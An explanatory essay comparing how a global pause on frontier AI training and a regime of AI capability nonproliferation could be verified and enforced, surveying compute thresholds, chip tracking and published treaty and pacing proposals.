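# Enforcing a pause on frontier AI compared with enforcing nonproliferation of AI capabilities

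## The two kinds of restraint and what enforcing them means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Two of the many limits proposed by people who study their dangers are easy to confuse. A frontier pause is a rule that nobody may develop AI more capable than a set level, usually that of the best system when the rule begins. Capability nonproliferation is a set of rules to keep a dangerous ability that some AI system already has from spreading to more people, companies or states. Nonproliferation lets the leading developers keep building more capable systems, which a pause forbids, provided that only a few people or organizations have access to what they build.

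Enforcing a pause differs from enforcing nonproliferation largely because a powerful model takes an industrial-scale effort to build but can be copied onto a hard drive.

### How developers train and run a model

A model of this kind is a network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Developers train it by repeatedly running examples through the network and adjusting the weights whenever the output is wrong, until the outputs are good. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result with chosen examples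 and rewards for good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training produces the finished weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model, which is called inference. Inference for a single user needs far less hardware than training did, though serving millions of customers needs a great deal. Newer "reasoning" systems also use extra computing power during inference to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from this extra computation during inference. A rule that capped only pre-training would not limit either of these.

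Compute means the computing power used for training and inference, which comes chiefly from specialised AI chips. People measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of equipment that matches the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. By January 2026 the AI chips sold worldwide totalled more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

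A simple formula connects the two units:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a run achieves 40 percent of that, 100,000 chips need about 145 days to reach 5×10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand chips need about 40 years, and eight chips need nearly 5,000 years. Regulators who limit only the largest training runs can therefore ignore a hobbyist with eight chips. But eight chips are enough to run many finished models, so regulators who restrict who may run those models can't ignore the hobbyist.

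A developer also decides how other people can use its finished model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer can then refuse requests, filter answers and close accounts. Or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release. Its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use it where no one is monitoring them.

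A model's abilities can spread even if its weights stay secret. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, which gives the student some of the teacher's ability. Some researchers have fine-tuned a highly capable student on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation can spread the abilities of the best models, but it cannot by itself improve those models because it needs an existing teacher. It is therefore a much bigger problem for nonproliferation than for a pause.

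### A pause and a nonproliferation rule in practice

In one possible pause, the main AI powers could agree that for five years nobody may carry out a training run of more than 5×10²⁶ FLOP. This limit is a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule bans an activity, requires a licence for it or puts it under monitoring. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, used because nobody can measure the capability of a model that doesn't exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) cautions that even if inspectors prove that a run stayed below the threshold, a separate analysis is needed to determine whether that keeps the resulting model within safe limits.

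Pacing is a milder restraint than a pause. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. A pause is then the extreme case, in which no such AIs appear while the rule lasts. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading developers, calls for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But he describes stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

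The word "nonproliferation" comes from nuclear weapons policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* recounts that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The essay attributes whatever success this has had to a physical bottleneck, the enriched uranium needed for a bomb.

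Suppose a company discovers that its new model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A nonproliferation rule for AI might forbid the company to publish the weights and require it to protect them from theft and add safeguards that make the model refuse such requests. Developers already do some of this voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices building biological weapons. The policy researcher Helen Toner describes a fuller programme that combines locked-down weights and safeguards against misuse with the tracking of advanced chips. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she criticizes that programme as a long-term answer, though not every measure in it.

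Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinction in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, where they describe existing strategies as attempts to affect which AI systems get developed and how those systems diffuse. They urge complementing both with adaptation, which means reducing the harm that a given capability does once it has spread to a given extent. Examples would include better vaccines and better-defended power grids. Adaptation does not restrain developers, but it affects how long a restraint has to last.

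The same policy can serve either kind of restraint. The United States, for example, restricts exports of high-end AI chips to a number of countries. These controls could support a pause by keeping states that have not joined it from assembling the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier run may need. They would not amount to a pause on their own, since developers in the exporting country could keep building. The controls could also be used for nonproliferation, to help stop a small group from running a dangerous model that already exists, but they would then have to catch shipments of eight chips. Toner considers export controls fairly realistic against what Toner calls frontier targets, such as world-class clusters, and useless against fixed-capability targets, such as eight chips in a basement. We therefore cannot infer much about either restraint from a figure for smuggled chips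 until we know how many chips the violator needed.

Whether a pause or nonproliferation is more worth enforcing depends on how hard alignment, making AI systems reliably do what people intend, proves to be. A pause mainly gives safety researchers more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) similarly wants slower progress so that risk prevention can keep up. If alignment proves easy, misuse by people becomes the larger worry, which favours nonproliferation.

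### Verification, enforcement and deterrence

In everyday speech, "enforcing" an agreement covers everything from inspection to punishment. These parts need to be considered separately here because a restraint can be strong in one and hopeless in another.

Verification is checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. Baker and colleagues divide it into checking declared uses of large-scale compute and ruling out undeclared ones. For declared uses, inspectors have to establish that the chips did what the developer reports and that the work complied with the rules. Undeclared uses could take place in a known data centre, in a hidden one, or on a large, scattered collection of chips working together. If a state refuses to let inspectors in, Baker and colleagues argue, the other parties can presume a violation, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation.

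Enforcement is what governments or other authorities do to prevent, stop or punish a violation. They might withhold a licence, cut off the supply of chips, fine a company or impose sanctions on a state. Verification alone can document a violation but can't stop or punish it. Enforcement also tends to be too broad when authorities can't verify what is being done. Baker and colleagues give the example of American export controls, which block harmless uses of chips along with the military uses they are meant to stop. They suggest that checking how buyers use the chips could allow narrower controls.

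Deterrence works earlier, by influencing the decision to cheat. A government has a reason not to cheat if it expects to be caught and to lose more from being caught than it would gain by cheating. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists deterrence among the purposes of verification, along with detecting violations and letting honest parties show that they comply. The last purpose matters because two rivals that both prefer mutual restraint may still race ahead if neither can show the other that it has stopped.

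A chip that logs its work helps inspectors verify compliance, and if it also blocks forbidden jobs, it enforces the rules. Whoever controls the blocking has considerable power over everyone else's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Four questions and one claim

The comparison depends on four questions, the first of which is what inspectors must monitor. For a pause, the obvious thing to monitor is compute. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, large-scale AI development needs a lot of physical equipment, which outsiders can detect, count and withhold, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. But developers use their chips for research, training and inference alike, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes, so inspectors can't tell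 what the chips are being used for just by seeing the building. For nonproliferation, the list is longer and less physical. It includes model weights, outputs that a rival might use to distil a student model, API customers, and possibly small amounts of hardware.

An end condition is the date or event at which the parties mean to lift the restraint. It could be "five years from signature" or "when independent testers can show that more capable systems are safe", which is much harder to plan around.

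A pause and nonproliferation also differ in how many actors must comply. A pause has to bind everyone able to build beyond the permitted level, which at first may be only the few developers with enough chips. Nonproliferation has to bind everyone who holds the dangerous capability and keep it from everyone who might acquire it. Both numbers can change, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that efforts to control development and diffusion become less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows.

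Finally, enforcement depends on how visible a violation is and how soon it is detected. One large data centre, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, by Epoch AI's count, whereas a stolen copy of a model's weights fits in a bag. These are extreme cases. A careful violator of a pause would avoid the most conspicuous site, and could spread a training run over several data centres or get more out of a permitted model through post-training. Speed matters as much as visibility. Breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from the permitted level to the forbidden one, and the response window is the time in which the other parties can still respond effectively to a secret violation. If they discover the violation after that window has closed, the agreement has failed even though inspection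 worked.

We can use these questions to test the claim that nonproliferation is open-ended, while a pause can be time-limited. The reasoning is that a model that can help a novice make smallpox will be just as dangerous in ten years, so there is no obvious date to stop guarding it. Toner finds that people who advocate AI nonproliferation usually imply that it must last indefinitely. A pause, by contrast, can have an expiry date written into it.

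Either half of the claim could be wrong on its own. A pause with a set end date might have no acceptable way to end if the safety research it was meant to allow time for has not succeeded by then. Nonproliferation might be temporary if vaccines, software repairs and other adaptations make it tolerable for many actors to have the capability. A shorter restraint is also not necessarily easier to enforce. Enforcing a rule on every major power for five years could be harder than enforcing one on a handful of companies for decades.

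## What published proposals would require

The most detailed proposals for a pause set no expiry date. Some state the conditions under which developers could resume, and others leave the end open. The proposals also differ in whether they would limit the size of a training run, the ability of the finished model, or how soon a developer may use one model to build the next.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, has come closest to writing a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted fifteen articles meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*,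 a year-by-year story about a less restrictive plan called Plan A. The story, which is a recommendation and not a prediction, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A shorter proposal, from September 2026, would base the limit on breakout time.

Lifland and colleagues, also from the AI Futures Project, have outlined rules that could begin with American developers alone, as has Amodei. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed basing nonproliferation on compute security, information security and AI safeguards. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt is a former head of Google.

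### Where each proposal draws the line

MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The threshold for the ban is one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, so the rule is much stricter than a freeze at the present frontier. People could keep using existing models, but developers could only train new ones that were far smaller.

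A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running those models, but think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

Any fixed limit on compute weakens as researchers learn to do more with the same number of operations. In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. They would therefore ban research that advances general AI, though they concede that such a ban is normally a bad idea. Developers could use only techniques on an approved list for runs above 10²² FLOP. If algorithms improved anyway, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately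 lower the limits for 30 days. The United States and China would both have to agree to keep the lower limits after that.

Other proposals set different thresholds, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP in a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month and 10²⁷ in about 80 years. With 100,000 H100s, the same runs would take seven hours and about 290 days. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor clusters of a thousand chips under the lowest limit, but could safely ignore them under the highest. The highest limit would hardly pause frontier training, however, because it would permit a run twice the size of Grok 4's.

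Under Plan A, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba could keep training more capable models after an agreement in 2029, but only up to a capability ceiling that the United States and China would raise together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the ceiling would stop rising in the mid-2030s, at around the level of top human geniuses. The pause would begin only then, and until that point Plan A would be a form of pacing. It is almost the opposite of nonproliferation, since everyone in the world would have access to the resulting AIs, although the models themselves would stay in monitored data centres.

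The September 2026 proposal bases its limit on how long other parties would need to catch a violator. It would set the permitted level so that a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to get from there to gravely dangerous AI. This includes AI that could help someone carry out a biological attack, and AI capable of full recursive self-improvement, meaning it could design better versions of itself without human help. The approach is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The author also wants a year of warning, but sets a longer target because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment, and a breakout time estimated at one year might turn out to be four months.

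This rule could prohibit a model that isn't dangerous itself if it would help a violator quickly build one that is. The author would have the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1 destroyed. Governments could also lengthen the breakout time by limiting how many chips any organization may hold. In the author's rough example, a pause that permits GPT-6 is about as safe as one that permits the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips.

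Deleting weights has a limited effect because a violator could start from the best open-weight model. The author estimates that such models are six to eight months behind the leading ones, and that the leading ones are a year or two away from full recursive self-improvement. Even if every developer deleted its closed models, a violator would be only about 18 to 32 months from full recursive self-improvement at the present pace. Limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the two to three years.

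Amodei's plan for American legislation includes a speed limit. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. That wait could grow over time, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies be allowed to do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

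If each model has to wait before it helps build its successor, the wait limits how many such steps fit into a year, however fast the AIs work. A 14-day wait allows up to 26 steps, a wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six, and a nine-month wait allows one or two. Developers could still make progress during the wait with human researchers and older models, so a waiting period mainly prevents runaway acceleration and would do much less to slow ordinary development.

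Lifland and colleagues also describe a complete halt that would be simple to define. The American government could require companies to use all of their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training. A later rule might reserve 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Companies would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. Their preferred rule would limit risk itself, for example to less than a 1 percent chance per month of an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. The exact number would matter a lot, because a company that stayed just under that limit all year would run a risk of about 11 percent.

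Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's three pillars of nonproliferation are meant to keep terrorists and other malicious groups from getting AI they could use. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them. Information security means protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft. AI safeguards are technical measures that detect and block malicious requests. None of the pillars limits what the leading developers may build. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on deterrence to restrain the great powers, with each state expecting rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI.

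### Who must join and what inspectors would watch

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developers would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that the pause has to be global, though the United States and China would run it. Those two countries would at first be the only members of the treaty's governing council, which could act only if both agreed.

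Other states would have a practical reason to join. Members could own AI chips under supervision and buy more, while member governments would normally block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to non-members. The pause MIRI proposes therefore depends on nonproliferation of hardware to keep non-members from building the AI systems that members have agreed not to build.

Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site. It would update its register every 90 days. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold to match the limits on training. By their calculation, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of a legal, unregistered cluster could not quickly train a forbidden model. They admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may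 be quite difficult to find.

American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP in writing and be present at the site. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If inspectors could not tell what a set of AI chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

To enforce the research ban, governments would also interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would still have to monitor people and ideas as well as data centres, which reduces the advantage a pause has over nonproliferation.

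Under Plan A, the United States and China would move almost all AI chips into data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent would still have been a substantial amount in January 2026, about 225,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, though presumably no single violator would have held them all. Other countries would have little say in the agreement, but would get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

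The September 2026 proposal likewise treats China as the main party the United States would have to bring in. Inspectors would need to monitor existing chips, and governments would ban research on more efficient algorithms.

American legislation would need far fewer participants. Lifland and colleagues would give outside auditors extensive access to AI companies to check how they use their compute. Amodei wants "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work within a company with access like an employee's. Both plans also consider China. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to distil from and less to steal. They want domestic rules to lead to an international agreement as early as possible.

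Amodei's plan is the mildest for the frontier, but it still includes some nonproliferation. It combines slower development at home with restrictions abroad, and would keep export controls while the United States seeks cooperation with China on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose.

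Nonproliferation would require less of each participant than a pause, because no major power would have to stop its own AI progress. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that every nation, including rivals, has an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. But nonproliferation would need cooperation from many more people. A single lapse by a chip dealer, a developer's security staff or a company that rents out a capable model might be enough to let the capability spread.

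### What would happen after a breach

The MIRI treaty has the most complete procedure for handling suspected cheating. A government that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation. The accused government must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The council can then order an inspection, and the accused must admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the inspectors find a violation, the council can require closer monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions.

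The council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China, its first two members and the countries with the most advanced AI industries, could each veto an inspection of their own sites. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this weakness by letting the two countries run their own verification and by allowing any member to act on credible evidence without waiting for the council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage another country's AI development with cyberattacks or destroy the hardware by military force. The other members would promise not to retaliate if the action was necessary and proportionate, but a nuclear-armed state seems very unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own data centres.

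A member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its registered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states could still use force against it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

Plan A depends more openly on deterrence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discusses enforcement through "mutually assured compute destruction" in 80,000 Hours' interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan details how to make compute visible to both governments but includes no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on when to raise the plan's ceiling, and each would have reasons to want a different answer.

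Under the September 2026 proposal, a breach could lead to tighter limits for everyone. If someone published an algorithm that made training 20 percent more efficient, for example, or an open-weight model above the permitted level, violators could reach dangerous AI sooner. The authorities would then lower the permitted capability or the number of chips each organization may hold. This would restore the breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to reach dangerous AI, but developers who had kept the rules would bear much of the burden. The author also expects a robust pause to allow force against the worst violators.

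Amodei's plan would give the US government power to block risky training. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should be free to go beyond the federal rules in most areas, and that a company that follows those rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

Failures are hardest to remedy under nonproliferation. A developer can close the account of a customer who asks for help with a weapon, and a government can prosecute a smuggler, but neither can recover model weights that thieves have copied. The second of the three pillars, protecting weights from theft, therefore has to work almost perfectly from the start.

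### How each restraint would end

| Proposal | Main rule | Who must join | What inspectors watch | Answer to a breach | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty, by Scher and colleagues | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²² | United States and China first, then all states | Chips, factories, training runs, researchers | Inspections, sanctions, force as a last resort | Unlimited duration; conditions suggested outside the articles |
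| Plan A | A rising capability ceiling, then a pause at top-human level | United States and China, with others as observers | Nearly all AI chips, in audited data centres | Threat to destroy compute | When alignment is solved, perhaps 2040 |
| September 2026 proposal | Stay two to three years away from dangerous AI | Chiefly the United States and China | Models, chips, research on efficiency | Tighter limits for everyone, force against the worst violators | No date or condition |
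| Temporary US pause, by Lifland and colleagues | All compute goes to serving customers | US developers | How companies use compute | Action by US regulators | When rules for safer training are ready |
| Amodei | Wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | US developers | Work inside the companies | Government can block risky training; liability for harm | Each wait ends by itself, then recurs with the next such model |
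| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Keep dangerous AI from malicious groups | States, chip sellers and developers | Chips, weights, users | Chiefly prevention | No date or condition |

Plan A is the only one of these with a calendar date for resuming, and that date is more of a guess than a deadline. Astral Codex Ten explains that superintelligence arrives soon after 2040 for the sake of the story, and that if trustworthy AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure of their safety work, people should give them until 2100. The AI Futures Project still wants to finish the dangerous part within a decade or two, partly because it doubts that the agreement would survive much longer. It considered and rejected a complete and permanent pause, which *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls Plan S.

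The MIRI draft treaty has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. Elsewhere in the paper, Scher and colleagues suggest that lifting the restrictions might be justified once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems successfully over several years, experts agree that their methods work for superintelligence, and there is a cautious, globally monitored project to develop superintelligence. This could take decades. Because amendments need consensus in the council, either the United States or China could block an agreement to end the halt.

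The pause that Lifland and colleagues describe comes closest to being temporary. They see it as a stopgap until the government has measures that allow companies to resume training. Its end depends on officials and auditors being ready, which is much more predictable than solving alignment, although a government could be slow. Amodei's 60 to 90 days is shorter still, but that is the length of each wait, not of the law that imposes it.

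The three pillars have no end date and no condition for relaxing them, which fits Toner's observation that advocates of nonproliferation usually imply it must last indefinitely. A pause may lead to the same commitment. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their halt that include strong controls on misuse and proliferation. If governments followed that advice, they could not end the pause until they had a working nonproliferation regime, and they would then have to keep enforcing it while AI became more capable.

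## Arguments about how long each restraint must last

The belief that nonproliferation has to last longer than a pause is based on two trends in the cost of AI. Each year's best model costs more to train than the previous year's, while the cost of matching any earlier model falls. Toner uses these trends to argue against nonproliferation as a long-term policy. But they also make a long pause harder to enforce, because a forbidden model keeps getting cheaper to train while the pause lasts.

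### Why a fixed level of ability is hard to contain

Toner agrees with the people she criticizes that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that some groups will try, and that nobody can reliably stop them yet. She rejects only their conclusion that governments must therefore keep such models out of most people's hands indefinitely.

Toner objects that nonproliferation would require governments to watch a growing number of people. A frontier target, such as "the most capable systems in the world", always covers only the few organizations that can afford the largest clusters. A fixed-capability target, such as "any model that can help a novice make smallpox", covers the same few organizations at first, but more and more people as costs fall. If such a model cost $500 million to train when it first appeared, and the cost fell threefold each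 year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, it would cost about $2 million after five years and less than $10,000 after ten. Toner says it often takes only a couple of years for a task that needed a world-class cluster to become possible on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip.

She asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had developed in the same way, with a small bomb requiring less and less uranium and enrichment. Inspectors could begin by guarding large stocks of uranium and a few advanced enrichment plants. Later they would have to track ever smaller quantities, and eventually scrutinize anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Their work would grow more invasive and less effective. Real nuclear technology did not develop this way, so the long life of nuclear nonproliferation is weak evidence of how long an AI version could last.

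In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues similarly argued that limits on an absolute level of ability would apply to ever smaller actors, perhaps one day including individual citizens, while limits on relative ability might remain feasible.

This is a good argument against trying to contain a fixed capability forever. It favours a pause only while the pause targets the frontier, which it does for a short time at most.

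### What happens when the frontier stops moving

The limit in a pause matches the frontier on the day the rule begins, then stays fixed while chips and training methods improve. By 2036, a ban on anything better than the best model of 2026 would be as much a fixed-capability target as a ban on anything that can help make smallpox. A hobbyist could by then afford to train the $500 million model, unless something had slowed the fall in costs. By contrast, a rule that always applied to the ten largest training runs in the world would remain a frontier target however long it lasted.

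Some supporters of a pause acknowledge that better algorithms would undermine it. Peter Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a treaty like the one his own organization, MIRI, has drafted would require governments to keep lowering the limit on compute as algorithms improved. Eventually, a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor would be enough to train a dangerous model. If a single consumer chip were enough, Barnett writes, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible. He expects that holding back progress for more than a few months would require some restrictions on research.

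Matthew Barnett, a critic of long pauses and not the Barnett at MIRI, argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with only about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million at the time. He bases this on an estimate of the human brain's computing power. MIRI's treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the estimate is right and research continues, a developer could one day train human-level AI in a run that needs approval but isn't banned. The treaty's authorities would then have to lower the limit, which the treaty allows them to do.

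So a long pause shares the main difficulty of nonproliferation, though not all of it. If the pause starts early enough, the forbidden models don't exist yet, so there are no weights to steal or outputs to distil, and a violator has to train a model from scratch. Because training takes so many more chips than running a finished model, Peter Barnett thinks governments can restrain training much more easily than use.

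This advantage disappears if a dangerous model is built before the pause begins. Its developer may be unable to convince other states that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Peter Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A government that paused after building such a model would have to enforce both the pause and nonproliferation.

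A pause can also slow the fall in costs, which nonproliferation can't easily do. Under nonproliferation, the leading developers keep looking for better methods, chipmakers keep improving chips, and each new model is more useful to anyone who manages to distil it. A pause that included a ban on research would stop much of this progress. If it cut the yearly fall in costs from threefold to one and a half, the $500 million model would still cost almost $9 million after ten years. Hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a state easily could, as could a rich company with somewhere to hide the chips.

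The pause then depends on the research ban, the part that inspectors would find hardest to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends nonproliferation as a backup. Research organizations would secure their algorithms and data, and governments would try to stop the spread of AIs that could automate the forbidden research. A state that obtained a leaked secret might keep it from others, which would at least slow its spread. The paper also suggests limits on new models, such as capping computer code at 5 percent of their training data and capping their scores on tests of AI research ability. But testers cannot currently establish an upper bound on what a model can do, according to the paper. A pause that lasted more than a few months would therefore need its own nonproliferation regime, covering ideas as well as chips.

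The September 2026 proposal *AI breakout time* offers a partial answer to the frozen frontier, because authorities would lower the permitted level or the limit on chips whenever training became more efficient. *AI breakout time* predicts that progress will speed up near the top, with the last 20 percent of the way to dangerous AI taking less time than the 20 percent before it. A small reduction in the permitted level could therefore gain a lot of time. However, lowering that level would require verified deletion, which Peter Barnett says nobody yet knows how to do. Reducing the number of chips looks more dependable, since inspectors can at least count chips.

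### Why a few years may be feasible and decades may not

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes a middle position in an early 2026 essay. He guesses that for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, a large coalition of committed countries could control compute well enough to be reasonably confident that nobody was building AI that could end the world. But he thinks the difficulty of restricting algorithms might make a pause lasting decades unworkable.

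He calculates that a project with a small fraction of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader within a few years if algorithms kept improving at their past rate. That rate might well fall during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AIs that do research could also raise it. Over a longer period, more actors would become able to build dangerous AI, and there would be more elections and changes of leadership after which a member might withdraw.

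Governments could try to overcome these problems with surveillance. Carlsmith thinks a serious national government could enforce a research ban fairly well at home. The United States might be confident that China had no new data centres, but it would be much less confident that China had no secret team working on algorithms. Carlsmith thinks the monitoring needed to rule out every such project in the world would itself be frightening. Suspicion could also end a pause well before anyone cheated successfully. If each government assumes that the other's researchers are still working, it has a reason to let its own continue, and perhaps to leave the agreement early.

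Carlsmith still considers a short pause worthwhile, because he expects the first years of extra safety research to be the most valuable. Safe superintelligence might eliminate many other dangers, so each year of delay exposes people to them for another year. Carlsmith puts this added risk at about 0.75 percent a year if it is measured as the average person's risk of dying, or 0.1 percent if it is measured as humanity's risk of a catastrophe unrelated to AI. In his rough model, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that.

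For example, if a year of research would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20 percent to 17 percent, it makes sense to wait on either measure. If it would only cut the risk from 3 percent to 2.95 percent, going ahead is better under the model, despite an almost 3 percent chance of catastrophe. Many supporters of a pause would refuse to go ahead without something close to proof that the next system was safe. Carlsmith thinks such high standards are a mistake because waiting also has risks. A government that follows his model might need to enforce a pause for only a few years, whereas one that insists on near certainty has to plan for decades of inspections.

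Carlsmith also doubts that one long pause is the right design. He prefers rules that let development proceed in approved steps, which he calls green-lighting. Before each step, a developer would have to show that the next system was safe enough, and the restraint would then apply to the following step. If unapproved projects were catching up, regulators could adjust the standard. *AI breakout time* proposes almost the opposite remedy, which is to lower the permitted level to keep violators far from danger, whereas green-lighting may raise it so that careful developers stay ahead of them.

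Within one country, approved steps could work much as they do in aviation. A company would give a regulator a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe, and the regulator would not have to build any AI itself. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see who could play the regulator's role between rival countries. An American safety case might contain the country's most valuable AI secrets, and American officials would assume that anything they showed to an international body would soon reach China. Leaked secrets could help covert projects in China or elsewhere, so each approval might shorten the time the restraint could last.

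The steps could also take a long time in total. *We're Not Ready*, an earlier essay, similarly describes pausing until it is clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then pausing again before developers go beyond that point. It says it is plausible that this cycle should continue for decades or more. If Carlsmith is right about enforcement, the rules might fail before the last step.

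### Dates, conditions and the limits of enforcement

People who call a restraint time-limited may mean that it expires on a set date, ends when a condition is met, or can be enforced only for a limited time. These are different properties, since a treaty set to expire in 2031 might become unenforceable in 2029, and so might a treaty with no end date.

A set end date is the easiest kind of limit to write down and check. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, grades several ways of ending or relaxing an agreement. He rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy, since the date may arrive when AI is still dangerous or long after it has become safe. Companies that expect the limit to expire can also spend the last year or two preparing to scale up, and negotiators might have to forbid some of those preparations too.

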